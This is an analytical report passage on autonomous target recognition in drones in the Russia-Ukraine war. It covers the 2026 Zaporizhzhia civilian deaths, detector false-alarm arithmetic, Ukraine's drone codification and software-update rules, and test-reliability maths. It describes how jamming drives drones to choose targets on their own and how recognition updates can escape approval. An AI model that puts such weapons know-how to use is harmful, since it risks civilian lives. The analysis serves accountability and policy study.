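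To reach 97 percent on the busy road, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall fortyfold, from 5 percent to 0.125 percent. Sending the drone to the other area achieves the same result with no change to the software. The commander who chooses the search area therefore determines much of the error rate, perhaps without knowing the detector's figures.

The calculation assumes that errors on different vehicles are independent. In practice they cluster, because a detector that mistakes one olive-green pickup for an army vehicle will probably mistake the next one too. Error rates also vary by place, so a false-alarm rate measured over open fields may not hold in a town. Ranking vehicles by detector score helps a little, since real military vehicles tend to score higher, but only when the drone has both military and civilian vehicles in view at once.

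Decoys also change the mix. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an October interview with Maksym Savanevskyi about AI guidance, discusses dummy targets. If the army put three convincing dummies on the busy road and the detector had a 90 percent chance of flagging each, the real military share of flags would drop from 47 to 28 percent and the civilian share from 53 to 31 percent, because the dummies would draw some of the attacks.

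The public accounts of Russian systems contain no measured detection or false-alarm rates to put into this formula. The closest evidence is a remark by Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute. According to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* (2026), he wrote in December that automatic recognition on Russia's long-range drones and cruise missiles often produces a considerable number of false positives, and that nobody should use it without a human. He gave no figure. A detector like the one in the example could produce many false positives over a city and still seem very accurate over a trench line, so his remark reflects where Russia is using these weapons as much as how good the software is.

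### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 km from the front. It failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48 (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

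The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian broadcaster's detailed retelling of that report, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, the software reportedly chose the exact target itself, most likely propane cylinders, because its developers had trained it to recognise and strike them.

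Ukrainian air-defence commanders were the first to conclude that software was guiding the drones, because the drones carried Nvidia computers and had no antennas. Drone experts and a forensic team then examined the wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

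*NYT* (2026), from the independent Russian news site Meduza, adds some circumstantial evidence. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and Russia was launching them in waves. Before 6 July, Ukraine had also found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. By 1 July, Beskrestnov had reported a Molniya attack without a pilot, according to Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026).

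Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and that it sells to students, developers and start-ups. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia but said resellers offer it widely. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She described the strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

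The evidence varies in strength. The missing antennas make it very unlikely that anyone was steering the drone by radio, but a drone without antennas can also fly a stored route to stored coordinates. Antena 3 argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but this computer also held terrain images, and matching a camera's view against them takes computing power. A drone that navigates this way without satellites needs a camera and a fast computer even if it never chooses a target.

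The recognition code is much better evidence because it shows that the developers prepared the software to look for particular objects, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need to do. However, the published accounts mention only Ukrainian examiners, and the code cannot show what the camera saw in the last seconds or which object the software had selected when the drone hit the wall. The claim that the target was the propane cylinders is an inference from the list of trained targets and from where the drone was heading.

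It is also unclear how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed three people. Some of the AI-guided drones had failed to explode, and Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the newspaper's article. This matters little if the fatal drone was the same type as the others in its group, and nothing in the accounts suggests otherwise.

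There is good evidence that no pilot was controlling the drone. If the Ukrainian reading of the code is right, there is also good evidence that this type of drone carries target-recognition software. It is plausible that the software chose the cylinders on 6 July, but nobody has shown this directly.

### Did the software choose the target?

Ruberry's (2026) headline was *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Bondar was more careful, noting that this technology does not amount to full autonomy at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's Greek report *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*.

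The disagreement is about what counted as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person chose it before launch and the software chose only where on the site to strike, which is close to terminal homing. If it was a propane cylinder, the software chose it from among the objects it found, and the Molniya meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Either way, this was area search, but the area was perhaps only a hundred metres across and the commander knew roughly what was there.

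Somebody sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, with a profile that apparently described ordinary civilian equipment. A recognition error did not cause these deaths, because a drone with a perfect detector would have attacked the station too. Any question of responsibility has to start with the person who picked the station. The drone then failed to fly around a building, which is a navigation fault.

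Local air-defence officials said that Russia had aimed its test drones in Zaporizhzhia at petrol pumps, gas cylinders and military recruitment centres, but they didn't know why it chose these targets. One possible reason is that petrol stations stay where they are, look much alike and burn visibly, so a developer can tell whether a test worked even though the drone sends nothing back. Russian reconnaissance drones often film strikes, and Ukrainian officials believe that informants in the city report the damage.

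The Zaporizhzhia deaths may not have been the first that software caused in this war. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed a test from about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. That is the widest possible target profile, but it is less reckless on a stretch of front that civilians have left than it would be in Zaporizhzhia, so the choice of area is again decisive.

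### The V2U and the MS001

The V2U is a fixed-wing drone, like the Molniya. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists parts Ukrainian intelligence found in it, including a Jetson Orin, an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller, and Chinese motors and batteries. The drone navigates by map comparison, which Ukrainian intelligence saw as a way around satellite navigation jamming.

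The dates for the V2U's target selection don't quite fit together. Ukrainian intelligence, which describes the drone as able to select targets, put its arrival in February 2025. Air-defence experts cited by Antena 3 say Russia started testing self-targeting on the V2U only a few months before it began flying AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026. Some of the V2U tests covered only the last stretch of the flight, after a person had chosen the target. The drone may have flown for a year before its developers let it use the full capability, or the early reports may have described what its hardware could do rather than what it did.

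The evidence for the MS001, a version of the Shahed (which Russia calls the Geran), is even weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov's claim that the MS001 uses thermal vision to identify targets without coordinates. Ukraine intercepted one in the Sumy region, so the hardware is real, but the claim that it "decides" rests mainly on his description.

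These computers are easy to move from one weapon to another. Ukrainian intelligence reported in August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile, and The Insider notes that Nvidia's markings date the module to March 2025, long after Western export restrictions began. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and AIN, a technology site, lists portability between weapons as one reason for the spread of AI guidance, along with low cost, small size and modest power needs. American Tomahawk missiles were already matching a camera's view to stored terrain in the 1980s, the study adds, but the search for a target at the end of the flight is new.

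### Kyiv, September to December 2026

Long-range drones show most clearly how jamming can lead to area search, because their operators tried several other solutions first. After losing the use of Starlink early in 2026, Russia turned to mesh networks, in which each drone's radio relays signals to the next. The chain begins at ground stations near the front or at the Russian and Belarusian borders, according to Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*.

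On 29 September Russian forces released footage of a jet-powered Geran-5 drone striking a business centre in Kyiv. An operator controlled the drone remotely despite the jammers around the city. Beskrestnov explained that a second jet drone circled almost 3 km above, relaying the signal and filming. From that height the horizon is nearly 200 km away, so terrain hardly blocks the link. "They are now operating essentially like FPV drones," a Ukrainian Defence Ministry source told Moroziuk. As late as October, a person was still choosing the target in some of Russia's most precise strikes on the capital.

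In late September, a strike on a moving locomotive in the Odesa region killed two railway workers. It is ambiguous for the same reason. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* gives the strike as an example of the new generation of drones and cites Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's Air Force, who said the Geran-4 has machine vision that can recognise and track objects. "Locomotive" is also one of the classes Beskrestnov found in the Molniya. But a pilot could have steered the drone into the train over a mesh link, and Cherevashenko said it was hard to judge how widely Russia uses AI.

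On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight. According to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026), the Air Force counted 35 jet drones that day, 29 of which headed for the capital between 13:00 and 18:00, and most resembled the Geran-5. Infokava's *Russian daytime jet-drone attack on Kyiv kills 10, damages German embassy* reports that Kyiv's emergency service counted 10 dead that evening, while the mayor put the toll at nine. One drone came down about 30 m from the German embassy.

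The same day, Beskrestnov said in UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026) that Ukraine had built two electronic-warfare "domes" over the city, one that stopped the drones from using satellite navigation and another that cut their radio control. He said Russia was therefore hitting Kyiv "at random" using the drones' own guidance. If he is right, jamming did what the first of the three causal claims predicts within about two months. It removed the person from the last part of the flight, but Russia kept sending the drones.

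He told the Ukrainian magazine Focus, in *"Шахеди" стають ракетами* (2026), that under the standard program, a drone that jamming has cut off from its target keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel. Under another program, it attacks anywhere. The magazine puts the Geran-5's range at up to 950 km and its cruising speed at 450 to 600 km/h, and Beskrestnov had said that Russia launches from 400 km away. A drone that flew straight to Kyiv would have fuel for another 550 km, or roughly an hour. Kyiv is about 40 km across, so in principle the drone could cross it more than a dozen times.

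A city is the worst place for such a search. Suppose a profile describes a kind of power installation of which Kyiv has 5, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other buildings. A drone that passes over all 5 installations and 50,000 other buildings would flag about 4.5 installations and 50 other buildings, so 92 percent of its flags would be errors. These numbers are invented, but the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate is one-fiftieth that of the detector on the road.

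The pattern of damage alone cannot confirm Beskrestnov's account. A drone flying to a fixed point by visual navigation, without target recognition, would also miss if its position was slightly off, and Focus mentions that Russia uses such a system, called Susanin. Some of the destruction came from drones that Ukraine had shot down. Beskrestnov also had a reason to make the threat vivid, because he used the same statement to stress that Ukraine depends on its partners for effective interceptor missiles. As recently as 4 September, he had said it was only a matter of time before Gerans used neural networks to recognise targets.

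Other reports suggest the same. According to OBOZ.UA, Lee believes that Russia's 50th Drone Brigade, known as Varyag, uses AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans against Kyiv, and that some of the drones are fully autonomous while others combine remote and automated control. The Financial Times, as summarised in Vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі ШІ* (2026), reported that Russia was increasingly using AI target detection over Kyiv to get round jamming, and that a jammed drone could strike any building. On 3 December a jet drone hit a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people. Neither report establishes whether a given drone recognised its target or arrived at the wrong place.

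Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska warn that the daytime attacks help Russia train and calibrate autonomous systems, even though drones are more effective at night. This would make sense if the software depends on ordinary cameras. Another possible explanation is the greater willingness to take risks that Lee sees in central Kyiv, where Russia had rarely struck by day for fear of killing foreign diplomats.

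### Ukrainian tests and the state of the technology in late 2026

Ukraine was also testing weapons that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times at the end of July that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months, according to Antena 3. He said it had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. Nobody has independently checked his account, but the choice of targets would make mistakes less likely. A large fuel depot in a known place, with few similar objects nearby, falls in the favourable half of the base-rate table.

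Beskrestnov said in September that Ukraine was not yet using such recognition on a large scale and that Russia had overtaken it. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry has a system for strikes up to 200 km behind the front that marks targets it classifies as valid. This system may be an exception, depending on whether a person approves each target.

Two reports from 2025, a CSIS study with figures up to 2024 and a June report by the Institute for the Study of War, found that full autonomy was absent from the battlefield. That was a fair description of ordinary practice, although the Bakhmut test had probably already taken place without becoming public. By late 2026 the reports were out of date on one point, because Russia was repeatedly flying drones that several Ukrainian and American analysts believe selected their own targets. At least one Russian brigade was using them against cities.

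Terminal homing is still the common use of machine vision. Meduza wrote in August that machine vision was in use at scale only for locking onto a target that an operator had already chosen. Nobody has published a count of the drones on either side that search for targets. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that Lee expects Russia to build more Gerans and more cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI into both, even though automatic recognition still makes many errors.

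## How Ukraine updates and approves combat software

Recognition software goes out of date when the other side changes how its equipment looks. Russian crews now paint zebra-like stripes on their vehicles, and a drone whose software wasn't trained on images of those stripes may fly past a striped truck. The developer then has to get footage of striped trucks, retrain the model, and find a way to install the new version on drones that units already have. Ukraine mostly approves drones as finished products, so a software update like this can bypass the approval rules.

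### From new footage to a new version

According to CSIS, Delta, the Ukrainian military's battle-management system, takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text a day. Operators watch live drone video through a linked service called VEZHA and log what they see, such as a tank's position, with a screenshot. These logs are a good place to start looking for striped trucks.

People then have to label the images by drawing a box around each vehicle and naming its type. The Defence Ministry did not have enough staff for this, so volunteers and companies did much of it. To keep their work consistent, the ministry's Avengers team wrote common labelling rules on matters such as image resolution and season. Developers and military insiders told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling data can be among the slowest and most expensive parts of AI development.

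Some invented but plausible numbers show why. Labelling 2,000 images of striped vehicles at 20 seconds each takes a developer 11 hours. The developer then adds them to 18,000 older images, so that the network can still recognise ordinary trucks, and continues training the existing model. Going through all 20,000 images 20 times, at 200 images a second on one graphics card, takes 33 minutes.

Next, the developer compresses the model to fit the drone's small computer, usually by storing its numbers less precisely. Compression can change some of the model's outputs, so the developer should check the compressed version against the validation footage.

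The last step is loading the new version. A network of fixed stations, such as Zvook, can receive an update remotely, but an FPV drone in a crate is switched off, so somebody has to connect it to a computer. At five minutes each, 500 drones would take about 42 hours of work, longer than collecting the labels and retraining the model combined. The manufacturer can instead install the new version only on drones it has not yet delivered. Since an FPV drone flies once, a unit that uses 50 a day and has 500 in store would replace its whole stock in ten days.

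### Small models on cheap computers

Ukrainian developers keep their models small because a large one would run too slowly on computers cheap enough to lose. Video at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If a small model uses all of that time, a model that needs ten times as much computing takes a third of a second per frame, in which time a drone flying at 25 m/s covers 8 m. Retraining would also take about ten times as long, or five and a half hours in the example.

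Small models can also be more accurate on a narrow task. The Avengers team found that several specialised models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, analysed drone video much more accurately than a single model for all footage. Developers often start from free, public computer-vision models so they don't have to train a network to recognise basic shapes first.

However, a specialised model goes out of date more easily. In 2022 the Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. Russian forces then retreated from northern Ukraine and no longer drove freely past those cameras. This change, which was unrelated to jamming, made the models much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and angles.

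Specialisation also adds work. A manufacturer that fits three kinds of camera and keeps separate summer and winter models for each has six models to maintain. The stripes would require retraining as many as six, and a unit could end up with drones of the same type that recognise different things.

### What the ministry's data adds

A small manufacturer can collect footage from its own drones and from social media, but it may have only a few pictures of a new kind of camouflage. The Avengers team's "universal military data set" draws on many more sources. Vetted developers can train models on selected parts of it inside the ministry's protected environment, so sensitive footage stays there. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its drone's usual altitude, camera and resolution.

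This arrangement shortens the slowest steps because the images come already labelled. It also attracts foreign companies such as Quantum Systems, a German drone maker with a factory in Kyiv, which plans to train its target-recognition software on Ukrainian datasets. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia was trying to build an integrated system like Delta but was behind.

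Shared data can also spread mistakes. If labellers mark a civilian pickup as military, every company that trains on those images may teach its drones the same error. Companies using separate footage would be less likely to make identical mistakes.

### Three kinds of change

Developers and units change drone software for different reasons, and the changes carry different risks.

| Change | Typical example | What it alters | What can go wrong |
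|---|---|---|---|
| Radio settings | New channels within the band the radio can reach | Where and how long the pilot keeps control | The link fails earlier than expected |
| Flight software | Navigation without satellites, or a new lost-link behaviour | Where the drone goes and what it does alone | The drone goes off course or continues an attack it should abandon |
| Target profile | A new object class, a lower threshold or a retrained model | What the weapon attacks or offers to the pilot | The drone strikes a civilian or friendly object |

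Changing a drone's radio settings doesn't affect what its onboard software recognises. Flight software needs more care because it determines what the drone does when it loses its control link, and changing that response from landing to searching for targets can turn the drone into an autonomous weapon.

Changes to the target profile are the most serious because they alter what the weapon attacks, but they can be very small. If the model already recognises minivans, as ZIR's does, adding "minivan" to the list of permitted targets might take one line in a settings file.

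Retraining can change the target profile even when the list of targets stays the same. For example, a network that has learned to accept stripes on trucks might start to flag delivery vans with striped paintwork. A pilot using terminal homing can ignore a flagged van, but a drone searching an area on its own may attack it.

### Codification and its legal basis

Before the state buys a drone in quantity, it normally codifies the drone, giving it a catalogue entry so that the armed forces can buy and supply it. *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists the main legal acts. Order No. 673 of 2017 governs cataloguing, and Order No. 354 of May 2024 governs how the ministry supplies weapons under martial law.

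Ukraine had no law defining how to produce, buy and supply drones until the Cabinet of Ministers launched a pilot project in March 2023 under Resolution 256, according to StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank that compared state drone purchasing. The ministry's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement* explains that the government had to renew the project every year, which made planning hard for manufacturers. In December 2024 the Cabinet moved the drone rules into Resolution 1275, its general resolution on wartime defence purchases. The ministry's *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment* describes this as a new codification procedure for Ukrainian-made tactical drones and electronic-warfare equipment. The procedure lasts as long as martial law, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases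 during martial law*.

The manufacturer applies to the ministry's Main Directorate for Life Cycle Support, which assigns an expert to follow the application, but a military body has to formally request the catalogue entry. In *Аналіз регуляторного впливу*, an impact analysis from 2026, the ministry proposed replacing Order 673 so that the agency that signs the purchase contract could make this request directly. It expected the change to affect 990 companies.

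The ministry's *Codification of military equipment samples*, a guide that predates the 2026 reform, asks the manufacturer for five documents:

- a description with the product's name, purpose and performance figures
- a test programme and its methods
- a test report with records confirming each declared figure
- draft technical specifications
- a statement that it has a full set of design documents

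The manufacturer writes the test programme and runs the tests, and can apply to use military ranges through a state service called Iron Polygon. A military representative, an officer who oversees manufacturers for the ministry, then checks the design documents. A commission compares the test results with the declared performance. If the commission recommends approval, the product receives a catalogue number in the NATO system.

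The ministry says codification takes ten days if the documents are complete. That excludes the time to write them and run the tests, and the first purchase adds more time. At the Defence Procurement Agency, the ministry's buying arm, analysing an offer takes up to three working days. Approving it, telling the supplier and clearing the contract take about one working day each. The agency also checks the supplier's production capacity, but StateWatch gives no deadline for this check.

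### The wartime fast track

On 2 March 2026 the Cabinet amended several resolutions to speed up codification. *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian law firm Sayenko Kharenko, and dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense simplifies codification* describe the changes. The table compares the new rules with the earlier route.

| Step | Earlier route | Tactical drones since March 2026 |
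|---|---|---|
| Showing a need | A state customer confirms that it needs the product | No confirmation required |
| Technical specifications | The military representative approves the draft | The manufacturer approves them and enters them in a state register |
| Accepting deliveries | State quality control | The manufacturer's quality certificate |

The first change lets a company codify a drone before anyone in the army has asked for it. The second now gives the manufacturer final approval of the document that defines its product.

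The third began earlier, in February 2025, when a Cabinet resolution allowed the state to accept drones without sending its representatives if the manufacturer certified each one. UNN's *The government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment* (2025) reported that the manufacturer bases the certificate on its own tests and is responsible for its accuracy. The summaries of the 2026 reform don't mention any change to the test report that a new drone needs, so that requirement probably still applies.

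The fast track covers tactical drones. A long-range attack drone such as the Lyutyi may still have to pass state quality control, which makes some sense because it costs far more than an FPV drone and carries a much larger warhead.

### How many drones the ministry approves

In the first eight months of 2026 the ministry codified 1,526 models of weapons and equipment, up from 983 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). Of these, 565 were Ukrainian-made drone systems, or more than two a day. That is about four and a half times the monthly rate in the first nine months of 2024, when CSIS counted 140 drone systems approved.

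The March reform can't explain all of the increase, because codifications were already rising before it. It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from new designs, because the ministry's total includes "modernized" models, so a drone resubmitted with a better camera might be counted again.

Judging by these figures, the ministry can't be approving each software version as a new product. If the developers of those 565 drones released a new version every two months, they would produce about 3,400 versions a year, four times the number of drone systems the ministry now approves. If they retrained their models monthly, they would produce twice as many.

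### Guidance modules as separate products

Many Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules for other manufacturers to fit to their drones. If the state could codify only whole drones, it would have no simple way to buy such a module, and a module that worked on ten types of drone would need ten separate approvals.

The authorities therefore began to codify modules as separate products. The developer The Fourth Law had both its TFL-1 module and an FPV drone that carries it, the Lupinis-10-TFL-1, codified, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products*. The National Defence University had earlier issued a certificate of joint tests. Military units can also buy components directly, according to the ministry's *Government simplifies procurement of unmanned systems, electronic warfare equipment*, so a brigade could buy guidance modules and fit them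 to drones it already owns.

Under this arrangement, a new version released by a module's developer can reach every type of drone that carries the module without any changes by the drones' makers. A drone's catalogue entry therefore gives little information about which recognition software the drone is running.

### Does a new software version need a new approval?

A new version does not normally need a new codification. The ministry's guide has a procedure for changing a product that is already in the catalogue. The manufacturer must run type tests on the changed product if the change improves its performance, alters its operating conditions or the set of parts it comes with, or creates a new variant. The military representative agrees to the test programme, chooses the samples and takes part in the trials.

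For smaller changes, such as correcting an error that doesn't affect performance, the manufacturer only has to file a Notice of Change. The military representative approves the notice, and the ministry updates its copy of the specifications.

The guide does not mention software, so manufacturers have to work out how these rules apply to it. Adding a new frequency band to a drone's radio would probably count as better performance or a new variant. Changing channels within the declared band would probably need no paperwork. Adding satellite-free navigation changes the conditions in which the drone can operate, so it should require type tests.

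The retrained model is harder to classify. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that type tests are unnecessary because recognising striped trucks restores the drone's old performance. If the drone's specifications cover its range, speed and payload but not its list of targets, the manufacturer could argue that even a notice is unnecessary because nothing in them has changed. Under this reading, increasing the flight time would require tests with a military representative present, but adding a new class of target would not.

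The manufacturer also has a strong reason to read the rules this way. Type tests involve agreeing a programme, selecting samples, appointing a commission and writing a report, and the guide sets no deadline for any of these steps. A version that stays useful for a month could spend much of that month waiting for approval. The ministry could remove the ambiguity by requiring the specifications to list every object class that a drone or module may attack. A developer who added a class would then have to change the specifications and file at least a notice.

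The 2026 reform makes it less clear whether the military representative must approve changes to a specification. Manufacturers now approve their own specifications, so they may also be able to approve changes to them. The summaries of the reform don't settle this, but requiring the representative's signature on each change would fit poorly with rules that no longer require it on the original.

### Who can release a version to units

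The ministry's guide names no official who must release a software version to units. In practice, control over updates depends on who can access the drone's software. A unit can usually change radio channels and other open settings itself, but the encryption that protects recognition software from the enemy also tends to stop the unit from altering it. In that case, the developer decides when a new recognition model is ready, and the unit decides whether to install it or keep flying with the old one.

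Neither needs the ministry's permission under the published procedure, unless the change affects the specifications. The manufacturer's quality certificate guarantees each drone's declared characteristics, safety and technical condition on delivery. It presumably doesn't cover a model somebody loads later, so it is unclear who would be responsible if the new version attacked the wrong vehicle.

Some products have reached the front without going through any regular procedure. In April 2026 the Cabinet approved an experimental project that lets the ministry buy innovative products quickly and have units test them in combat. *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026), from Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP), says the project was meant to end the "unsystematic and uncontrolled arrival" of such products at combat units. The NACP reviewed the draft and objected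 that it set no grounds for deciding which products were worth buying, and the ministry accepted its recommendation.

### Is codification proof that a drone works?

Critics can point out that codification is a supply procedure. The ministry's impact analysis describes its purpose as building a common list of military property for a unified logistics system compatible with NATO's. The tests show only that a product meets the figures its manufacturer declared. A drone with a declared range of 5 km passes if it flies 5 km, even if the front needs 15, and none of the five required documents sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false alarm rate.

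Ivan Havryliuk, then first deputy defence minister, acknowledged that only some of the many available models were effective enough, according to Odessa Journal's *Ivan Havryliuk*. An anti-corruption programme that the NACP monitors describes the state's control over arms production as ineffective and unable to rule out deliveries of defective weapons. By October 2025, officials had fully or partly carried out three of the 13 measures meant to fix this, according to the NACP's *Summarized general information on the implementation of the program measures* (2025).

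Serhii Sternenko, an activist who raises money for drones, and his team estimated that about 60 percent of the FPV drones supplied under state orders were unusable or needed serious modification, according to dev.ua's *Enormous corruption or blind stupidity*. The estimate includes both drones that soldiers could repair and those they could not.

The manufacturers' association NAUDI has asked for mandatory quality control in a purchase of hundreds of thousands of fibre-optic drones, warning that the contract might go to the cheapest and least suitable ones (*NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones*, Censor.NET). Its members would benefit if the ministry excluded cheap competitors, but industries rarely ask for more inspection.

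Officials reply that a catalogue entry only makes a drone eligible for purchase, and that results at the front decide what the state buys. The ministry said the March 2026 reform separated the technical assessment of products from purchase planning. That month Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, signed an order basing the army's drone requirements on battlefield data and proven effectiveness, according to the NACP (2026). The General Staff would list the technical characteristics it needed without naming models, and a ranking compiled from several digital systems would determine which drones to buy. Fedorov said this would end the "zoo" of ineffective products that soldiers had to modify by hand in the trenches, according to NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation.

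Ranking drones by combat results addresses the complaint about useless drones well. A model that rarely hits anything should fall in the ranking even if its documents are impressive, and a manufacturer can't arrange combat results as easily as its own tests. The ranking works less well for recognition software, because hits on Russian vehicles raise a drone's position, while a strike on a civilian van may never enter the data, especially if the drone had lost its video link.

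A ranking by model also can't show that an update is bad unless the data include each drone's software version. A model could reach its rank with one version in April and be running another by June. If the new version performed worse, the model's rank would fall only after units had flown enough updated drones for the losses to affect it.

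## What is lost when testing is cut short

Under Ukraine's approval rules, a developer who retrains a recognition model can usually decide alone how many trials to run before units get the new version. Every trial uses up a drone or somebody's working day, and the units want the update now. Skipping trials saves time, but what is lost depends on how much the developer would have learned from them.

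### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose a developer launches ten drones at a test range and all ten hit. A drone that hits only 80 percent of the time would still produce that result in about one of every nine such tests, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11.

Reliability means the probability that a drone works on any one trial. If it is R, and one trial doesn't affect the next, then n trials in a row all succeed with probability Rⁿ. Engineers commonly ask for 95 percent confidence that the reliability is at least R. This means running enough trials that a drone with a reliability of only R would get through all of them at most 5 percent of the time. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

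n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails | Cost of the failure-free trials at $500 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | $14,500 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | $29,500 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | $149,500 |

A drone that works 99 percent of the time has only a 55 percent chance of passing such a test, with 59 trials and no failures, so a manufacturer that wants to demonstrate 95 percent reliability needs a product that is much more reliable than that.

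The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Fifty-nine flights over the same field on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to 59. Euromaidan Press gives the example of a model trained on too little variety of weather, which makes errors when snow covers the ground. Summer flights would not reveal this problem, however many there were.

A drone that searches for its own targets also needs trials in which it sees a civilian vehicle and must not attack. To show with the same confidence that it attacks fewer than one in 1,000 such vehicles, testers would have to try it on 2,995 different vehicles without a mistake. With recorded footage, at five seconds a clip, the whole set would take about four hours to run. But 3,000 frames of the same 30 cars would count as roughly 30 trials.

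Testing on footage checks only the recognition software, but a drone has many other parts that can fail. Brian Streem runs Vermeer, whose drones navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored images. He told Euromaidan Press that the neural network doing the matching was "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". If 36 parts each worked 99 percent of the time and failed independently, the whole drone would work about 70 percent of the time.

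### When the software changes every week

Suppose the developer releases a new version every week and can fly 30 trials between releases. If all 30 succeed, the developer has demonstrated a reliability of 90 percent. Demonstrating 99 percent would take 299 trials, or ten weeks, and by then units would be flying the tenth version. Running 299 trials for every weekly version would take about 15,500 flights a year and use up $7.8 million worth of drones.

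Developers therefore have to reuse old results. The usual method is regression testing, rerunning the tests that earlier versions passed to check that a change has not broken anything. In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace which parts of the program a changed line affects and trust the rest. Retraining can adjust every number in a neural network, so the new network may respond differently to any image, including images unrelated to the change. Earlier tests of the motors, battery and warhead still count in full, but earlier tests of recognition count only to the extent that the new network behaves like the old one.

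Suppose the old version passed 299 trials and each counts as a fifth of a trial of the new version. The old results then amount to about 60 trials, which supports a reliability of 95 percent instead of 99. The developer would need another 239 trials without a failure to get back to 99. Nobody knows the right fraction in advance, but it is probably higher when the developer has only added a few hundred images than when the network has a new design.

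Comparing two versions image by image can reveal new errors that a developer would miss by looking only at the overall score. Suppose the old version labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new one 9,200. The new version may have corrected 500 old errors and introduced 300 new ones. If most of those 300 are delivery vans that it now mistakes for army trucks, it is more dangerous on a busy road than the old version, despite its better score.

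Some companies may be producing new versions more than once a week. Merlin Hipp, the founder of Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his company's model was "learning with every mission flown". If he meant that the company retrains it between missions, each version stays fixed during testing, unlike the self-changing weapons that Lundgren and Wood warn about.

### How long to test

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose testing finds faults, the developer fixes them, and the hit probability after T weeks of testing is 0.8 − 0.4e^(−T/2). It starts at 40 percent and approaches 80, with most of the gain in the first few weeks. The enemy counters the weapon in week L, counting from the day testing begins, and after that it is useless. Its value is then:

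value = (0.8 − 0.4e^(−T/2)) × (L − T)

One more week of testing raises the hit probability for all the weeks that remain, but gives up a week of use. The best T is where the gain and the loss are equal:

0.2e^(−T/2) × (L − T) = 0.8 − 0.4e^(−T/2)

This gives about 2.2 weeks of testing for a weapon that the enemy counters after 12 weeks, and about 5 weeks for one that lasts 52. The table shows the number of hits for a unit that launches 100 drones a week.

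| Weeks of testing | Hit probability | Hits if countered in week 12 | Hits if countered in week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 480 | 2,080 |
| 1 | 56% | 613 | 2,843 |
| 2.2 | 67% | 654 | 3,321 |
| 5 | 77% | 537 | 3,606 |
| 8 | 79% | 317 | 3,488 |

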